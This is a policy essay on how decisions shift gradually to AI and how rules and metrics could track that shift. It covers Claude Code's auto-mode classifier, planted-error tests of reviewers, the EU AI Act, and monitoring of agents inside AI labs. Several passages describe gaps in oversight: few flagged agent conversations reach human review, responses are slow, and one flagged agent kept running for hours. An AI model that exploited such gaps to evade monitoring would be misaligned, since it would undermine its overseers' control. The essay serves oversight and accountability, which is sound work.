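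AI also receives far more public attention than scorecards did in 1958. Companies advertise it as revolutionary, which exposes them to Rayner's novelty trap. Researchers have warned about gradual disempowerment while people can still legislate. AI could also help inspectors search thousands of loan files for signs that officers merely follow the score.

People who pay attention to AI in general may still miss particular steps in automation. Hollywood's writers had a union and a contract they could use to bargain over AI. A clerk whose employer updates its accounting software may have neither, even if the new version makes decisions she used to make.

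## How far decisions have moved to AI, and what current rules examine

Published figures about AI often mix capability, use and delegation. Capability is what a system can do in a test, use is how much people work with it, and delegation is how much they let it decide. People can delegate decisions to a machine that is not very capable, as they did with Fair, Isaac's first scorecards.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which can take actions such as running programs, could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The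 best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both studies measured capability, so their results don't show how many research decisions laboratories leave to AI.

### Code and research inside AI companies

The share of code that AI writes measures how much AI is used, not how many decisions it makes. At Google, that share rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, and human developers review the result. The code counts the same whether a programmer specified every function in detail or asked for "a payment page" and left dozens of choices to the AI. Employers can also push the share up by setting targets. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist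 with 55% of code changes in some groups by the end of 2025.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation. By October 2026 AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, and the other 12% apparently did not. "Steering" could mean anything from rewriting the code to typing one sentence, so human control may be nominal for many of the changes in the 88%.

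Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, though AI had automated some parts of it. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI does much of the work while people still set the pace. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next models. The agents might be choosing which experiments to run or only scheduling them. If they choose the experiments, they are making decisions that would not show up in a count of AI-written code.

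OpenAI has published a similar measure. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The agents finished a sizeable minority without any. OpenAI said that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Several of its teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work. This saves time but may remove one way for newer researchers to learn from experienced ones.

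### Personal decisions

The largest study of people's private use of AI, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for signs that the user might come to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements, or let it make decisions that depend on personal values. Severe signs of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe signs of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

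The last of the three signs is the closest to delegation. Some users asked what to write to a partner, apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged and returned for the next message. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what people did afterwards. In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that a user had acted on the chatbot's guidance against their own values. The evidence was usually that the user came back and expressed regret, and the figure leaves out people who regretted it without telling the chatbot.

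Signs of potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, but the kind of people who give ratings may have changed. Users also rated the worrying conversations more favourably than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction would be unlikely to notice a problem. Under the study's definition, a person who lets a chatbot run her life would not count as disempowered if her life still reflected her values, even though she had delegated a great deal.

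### From approving to watching

The most direct evidence on delegation comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. This put users in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They could also let it act without asking and interrupt if something went wrong, which put them on the loop.

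Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's oversight of an AI agent changed with experience. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the tool 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent but had switched from approving its actions to monitoring them.

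The interruptions give this interpretation some support. In about a third of them, users supplied corrections or missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is a weaker sign of careful supervision. But programmers who distrusted the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may reflect who kept using it rather than a change in anyone's behavior.

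The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic suggests it happened because users came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. A regulator who examined the agent only when its model changed would have missed much of this growth.

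Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Almost half of all the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can test the result, so we can learn little from these figures about banks, hospitals or government offices.

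### A new default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped having Claude Code ask users for approval by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a second program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The change first applied to individual and small-team plans, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic delegated these approvals through an update to an existing product. Many customers had already delegated more, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting with permission checks switched off.

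Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't show whether people were still reading the requests. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. The table, calculated from the published results, compares their decisions with the classifier's.

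| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 requests. These results are much stronger evidence of nominal control than a low override rate, because every one of these commands should have been refused.

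The testers were not working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also benefits when its agent can work longer without stopping. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are less conclusive. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

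By contrast, when the agent showed users plans for whole tasks, they rejected 39% of them. So people may judge an AI's work well if it asks them a few important questions, but not if it asks hundreds of trivial ones. The experiment compared the classifier only with people who were asked many trivial questions.

### What starts a review under the EU's AI Act

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the new default, but the main AI laws do not seem to have required an independent review of it. The model was the same and the product was already on sale. This may be typical, with reviews applying to new models, releases and listed uses, but seldom to wider permissions or fewer human checks in a system already running.

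The broadest AI law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and *infers* from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the definition. The Act would therefore not apply to a simple program that a bank used to refuse loans to everyone without a permanent job, however many applications it decided.

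The Act's strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses. Credit scoring is on the list, but the other three cases, guns, autopilots and trading programs, are not. The Act excludes military systems, leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own safety laws, and does not list algorithmic trading.

The provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed before putting it on the market, and for credit scoring the provider does this itself. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If the loan desk moved from level 5 to level 6, the program would issue each loan unless the officer objected in time. This switch would probably not count as a substantial modification if the provider had described both settings in its first assessment.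 If the officer stayed at level 5 but stopped refusing anything, there would be no modification to assess.

The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Companies using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are sensible, and they don't force anyone to approve every action, a requirement that Anthropic argues would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. But they concern what overseers are able to do, so a bank could meet much of this standard by training its officers and giving them authority to overrule the program, even if they overruled it only once a year.

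### Systems already in use

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If a bank with such a system dismissed most of its loan officers without changing the system's design, the dismissals alone would not bring the system under those duties. The bank would still have to follow data protection law, including the SCHUFA ruling.

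Those duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's proposal for the postponement tied the cut-off for existing systems to the later start. This would give companies more time to comply, and more time to install systems that might never have to comply. The Commission explained that if one unit of a system was in service before the cut-off, the company could keep supplying identical units.

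One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The exemption for old systems doesn't cover the Act's outright bans, and high-risk systems meant for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A private lender's unchanged system has no such deadline.

### American rules and bills

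California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Giving an existing model permission to act without approval does not obviously modify the model, so it probably would not require a new report.

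Federal review is also tied mainly to releases. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials can also act against a model already in use. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, then allowed them back on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare argued that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. As of early November, the administration would not release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests consider how much a model may do without a person's approval.

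Members of Congress had put forward three main AI proposals by early December, none of which had become law. According to the newsletter Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would address gradual change in what models can do, but companies could delegate much more to a model whose capabilities stayed the same.

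### Provisions that respond to gradual change

The expectation holds fairly well for events that automatically start a review, but less well for continuing duties, several of which could apply when a company gives a running system more freedom.

| Provision | What it responds to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Lenders and public bodies must describe their human oversight of a high-risk system and update the description when it changes | The organisation judges for itself whether anything has changed, and nobody has to approve the update |
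| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers reconsider a model's risks if its tools or the way people use it change materially | Signing is voluntary, and the code concentrates on large-scale risks |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | From January 2027, businesses must explain software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as lending and hiring, and in many cases let people opt out | The rules do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved |
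| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended harm to others | It is not law, and most of it would start 18 months after it passed |

California's privacy rules are the clearest counterexample, because they apply when software has taken over the decision. They have no exemption for existing systems, so a business that already uses such software must comply by the same date as everyone else. To avoid the rules, a business needs someone who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An officer who signs without reading would not be enough. The state would still need evidence of what the officer does in practice, and German courts have had the same difficulty with SCHUFA.

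The EU's code could have applied to Anthropic's new default, since Anthropic has signed the code and an agent that no longer waits for approval has arguably gained new freedom. But Anthropic would have been the first to judge whether the change was material. Meta refused to sign the code.

### Models that never leave the building

A review before release cannot cover a model that is never released. Such a model may still write its developer's software, run experiments and help train its successor. The figures from Fortune and Google are about this kind of work, some of which may affect the public more than a new chatbot would.

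The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that put such models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to its recitals, which guide how courts read it, the duties should also not apply to a model that a company develops and uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises staff meetings would clearly be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for a public product might not be, because the product could hardly exist without it.

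California's SB 53 deals with internal models more directly. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model might evade oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of how they assess those risks, normally every three months. This is an important exception to the rule that review follows release, because the summaries are due whether or not the company has a new model.

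The companies carry out the assessments themselves, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A laboratory that gradually let an agent choose its experiments and allocate its computing power might reasonably conclude that no such incident had become more likely. It could then report that conclusion every quarter without telling the state how many decisions its researchers still made.

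## Measures and rules that would register cumulative change

Laboratories can keep quiet about how much they have delegated partly because few rules require them to measure it. The same is largely true of banks, hospitals and welfare offices, although their software already records much of what they would need to measure it.

### Five indicators of delegation

| Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
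|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed share | Decisions that take effect without anyone looking at them, as a share of all decisions | Trivial and serious decisions count equally unless someone weights them |
| Time per review | The median time a reviewer spends on a file, and the time a competent reviewer needs | A file can be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Override rate | The share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change | It falls if the machine improves, and also if reviewers stop checking |
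| Planted-error score | The share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers may recognise the planted files |
| Work with the system off | How fast and how accurately staff decide without it | Staff can prepare for a drill, but not for a real failure |

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect and the most ambiguous. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also recording why reviewers rejected something and how long they took, and warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight. If managers set a target for overrides, officers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI builds and tests, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine makes mistakes and an operator never overrides it, she isn't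 reviewing its output.

Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing are unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. The paper also cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so a company can't tell from accuracy alone how much work it can safely leave unreviewed.

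For the last indicator, a bank could switch off its lending program for one day each quarter and measure how many applications its officers process and how well they judge them. Trying to schedule the test would also show whether the bank can manage without the program for a day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends timing how long staff take to halt a system in an exercise.

### Four years at the loan desk

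Suppose a program makes lending recommendations and loan officers check each one. The officers override 8% in the first year and 0.5% in the fourth. The program may have become much better, or the officers may have stopped reading the recommendations.

To find out which, the bank puts 100 files with known errors into the officers' ordinary work each year. In one, the program has read a salary of $3,000 a month as $30,000. The bank withdraws these files before anyone receives a loan. The table shows invented results.

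| Year | Override rate | Planted errors caught, of 100 | Estimated errors by the program | Errors the officers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 80 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 4% | 68 | 588 | 188 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 35 | 143 | 93 |

The last two columns assume that officers override only when the program is wrong, and that they catch real errors as often as planted ones. In that case,

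*program's error rate* = *override rate* / *share of planted errors caught*

which gives 8% / 0.80 = 10% in the first year and 0.5% / 0.35 ≈ 1.4% in the fourth. If only the program had changed, the officers would still be catching 80 planted errors. If only the officers had changed, they would be catching about five. A score of 35 means that the program improved and the officers became less attentive.

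Fewer than half as many errors get past the officers as before, but the bank has lost most of its protection against a bad update. If the program went back to making 1,000 errors a year, the officers would now miss 650 of them, where they once missed 200. The bank could not have detected this loss of protection from the override rate.

The test takes the officers only about 17 hours a year in total, assuming 100 planted files at ten minutes each, though someone must also spend time inventing convincing errors.

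Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites evidence that tests using them can overstate detection. In its own experiment, all 20 reviews that included looking at a line exposing the wrong figure led to a correction, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews without that step. The bank could use results like these to improve its reviews, for instance by requiring officers to open the payslip.

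The same paper gives a rule for when an organisation could stop reviewing a kind of task altogether. If it can tolerate an error rate of *q*, it needs about 3/*q* consecutive clean audits, by the same arithmetic as for the space shuttle's safe flights. A bank that accepts one error in 1,000 would need 3,000 clean audits. The paper's 140 clean documents showed only that the error rate was probably below 2.1%.

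### What happened when airports planted errors

American airports have used planted errors for years. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags, and officers whose detection rate falls below a target must take more training. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database in 2013. The TSA said the causes included incompatible software on new X-ray machines. GAO later recorded its recommendation about the missing data as implemented.

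The TSA also tests its officers by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 a contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them. Officials suspected that the officers had known about the local tests. One small airport had trouble finding testers whom its screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the results with local managers more often. Organisations that plant errors should therefore have outsiders do it at least some of the time.

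A test also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. A later audit, reported by HSToday, found that the TSA had improved its covert testing but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses it discovered had not fully worked.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands also planted errors, but its participants were paid testers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found no published test of the employees who review AI agents' work inside the leading companies. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both the monitoring software and the staff. Their employer, Apollo Research, has a professional interest in such tests because it has tested monitoring software for Anthropic and OpenAI, but the lack of published tests is real.

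### Comparing with the first year

Suppose the bank investigates whenever the planted-error score drops by 20 points. The score drops by 12, 18 and 15 points in successive years, so a bank that compares each score only with the previous year's never investigates. A bank that compares each score with the first year's finds a 30-point drop by the third year and investigates. Using a fixed starting point prevents the shifting baseline that Pauly described, provided somebody recorded the starting point before the change began.

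Comparing the score with the previous year's still helps to identify the cause. If the score collapsed just after an update, the bank would want to know the trouble was recent.

Sensitive limits produce false alarms. If officers' true detection rate stayed at 80%, they would still score 75 or lower by chance in about one year in eight, so managers would soon learn to ignore an alarm set at a five-point drop. A 20-point limit would almost never produce a false alarm. The bank could use a tighter limit if it planted more errors. It would also have to refresh the test files, since an improved program no longer makes the mistakes it made in its first year, but it could keep some originals for comparison.

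Medical devices show how much a product can change when new versions aren't compared with a fixed baseline. In the United States, a manufacturer can usually sell a new device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may itself have qualified by comparison with an older one. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ancestry of one metal hip implant through 95 devices over more than five decades. The manufacturer had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many failed.

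### Rules that could act on the figures

Indicators matter more if a bad result obliges someone to do something. The table compares six arrangements that could use them.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring approval | A date | The operator applies again, and a regulator decides |
| Limit on total change | Changes since the last review exceed a set amount | The operator keeps count, and a regulator reviews |
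| UK algorithm register | A public body uses a tool within the register's scope | The body publishes a record |
| Canada's impact levels | A new system, a scheduled review, or a change in function or scope | The department assesses its own system and publishes the result |
| Change plan for medical AI | A significant change that the plan doesn't cover | The manufacturer applies to the drug regulator |
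| Metrics for automated AI research | Mostly the company's own decision to publish | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators |

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty that all these measures and rules face in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes would be cheap to correct.

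An expiring approval is one response to Collingridge's dilemma. It lets people start using something before they know its effects, and guarantees another decision once there is some evidence. The EU approves the active ingredients of pesticides this way, initially for at most ten years. When the weedkiller glyphosate came up for renewal in 2017, more than a million people signed a petition to ban it, and governments agreed to renew it for five years instead of the 15 the European Commission had first proposed. The expiry date created an occasion for this debate without a disaster, as Kingdon's account of scheduled renewals would predict.

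Reviews can fall behind, though. The next glyphosate decision was due in December 2022, but the EU's food safety agency needed more time, so the Commission extended the approval for a year, and the EU then renewed it for ten years. An operator has little reason to hurry if its approval continues until the regulator is ready, but if the approval lapses, a delay at the agency could shut down a useful system. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four or five years, but credit scoring needs no such certificate.

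If an operator changed its system quickly, a limit on total change would take effect sooner than a fixed date would. It would have caught the run of 7% changes in the earlier example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already applies this principle to medical devices. Under its 2017 guidance, a manufacturer deciding whether a modified device needs a new review should compare it with the version the agency last cleared, so small changes since then add up. However, the manufacturer makes the comparison itself, and the FDA's approach, like the FAA's, adds up changes to the product rather than decisions. An operator could keep its total under a limit on decisions by counting two related decisions as one.

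### Public registers

The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 so that public bodies could publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. Few did so while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* counts 125 records. It also reports that departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover their associated public bodies.

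Requiring records evidently worked better than encouraging them, but a requirement doesn't guarantee that the records will be useful. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative.

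A British record describes how people review the tool's output. It would help someone refused a benefit discover that a machine had a part in the decision, which they might otherwise never learn. But departments don't have to publish how often reviewers override the tool or catch planted errors, so a record could stay accurate for years while reviewers stopped checking. If departments published those figures every year and kept the old ones online, the register would also show how human review changed over time.

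Some secrecy is reasonable. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, a department may withhold information that would harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people to game the system. A tax office shouldn't publish the exact figures that lead to an audit, but it could still publish how often its inspectors disagree with the software.

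According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials studied in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is a more sensible aim than trust for this purpose, because a good record might give people reasons to trust a tool less.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's rules for federal departments come closer than any register to limiting delegation. A department must complete and publish an assessment before launching an automated decision system. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The total score places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

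A single score can hide a poor answer behind several good ones. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that such scores can create risks if people make errors or misinterpret them, especially where the tool comes with little guidance. The rule for the upper levels also allows nominal human control.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* includes a duty to update an assessment on a schedule as well as whenever a system's function or scope changes. The schedule matters more, because a system's function and scope stay the same when officials stop disagreeing with its output. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant modification requires a new assessment, but the directive covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which is another exemption for legacy systems.

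The government has also had to adjust its own timetable. It originally planned to review the directive every six months but changed this to every two years, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* records. Frequent reviews are expensive, and officials who can't keep up with them may treat them as a formality.

Compliance is hard to judge from outside. In 2024 a register compiled by the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden listed about 300 government uses of AI and automation, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those uses probably fell outside the directive, but the published assessments did not show how many.

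### Change plans for medical AI

A manufacturer that wants to improve its software every few months can't wait for a new regulatory review each time. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve plans for future changes, and the agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

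This reduces the burden of review, and officials keep control over the direction of change because they see the whole intended series at once. It also faces Collingridge's dilemma, because the FDA has to judge the later steps before anyone has seen the effects of the earlier ones. The changes should stay within the device's intended use, so a company probably couldn't use a plan to turn software that advises a doctor into software that makes the diagnosis alone.

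The software's advice could, however, become steadily more accurate while doctors became less careful, without any change to the software falling outside the plan. A regulator could address this by requiring tests, at agreed points, of how well doctors catch planted errors, and by suspending further changes if their score fell too far below its starting value. The plans are too new for there to be much evidence on whether patients do better or worse under them.

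### Measuring automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for research inside AI companies. Some measure delegation quite directly, such as how often staff use AI for high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems have permission to do. The metrics are meant to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

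Anthropic has since published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Measuring from a fixed starting point reveals this kind of change.

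An obvious weakness of the method is that it relies on Anthropic's own models to measure automation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was. An average can also conceal a line of research in which AI leads every task, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases separately.

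Monitoring software flags about 100,000 of the agents' conversations each week, or one or two in every thousand. Safety reviewers read about 50 of those, which is roughly one in every one or two million conversations overall. This count excludes engineers who read what their own agents produce.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long people take to respond. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people would need almost two years to examine them at the present rate of 50 a week. A company could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster.

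In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) raise the more basic objection that nobody has said what value of these metrics should make a company stop. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, work on it and any release that depends on it would stop until they can. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything.

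The proposal would attach consequences to the figures, and it would detect a loss of understanding even if someone had signed every approval. It is untested, and researchers might learn to prepare for the examination. Any clear limit also has a drawback. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, an AI researcher complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it was meant to prevent.

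The hardest objection to answer in this field is that disclosing the figures could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers have to take the reasoning largely on trust.

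California may be the first to make reporting mandatory. In November 2026 a state report recommended requiring companies to disclose information about automated AI research, establishing independent oversight, and creating a power to limit AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators have yet to act on these recommendations. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps combine them across the industry. Officials could then act on one company's numbers, and the public would at least learn whether delegation was rising overall. But if only the company and its regulator know that a machine makes a particular decision, other people can hardly debate whether it should.
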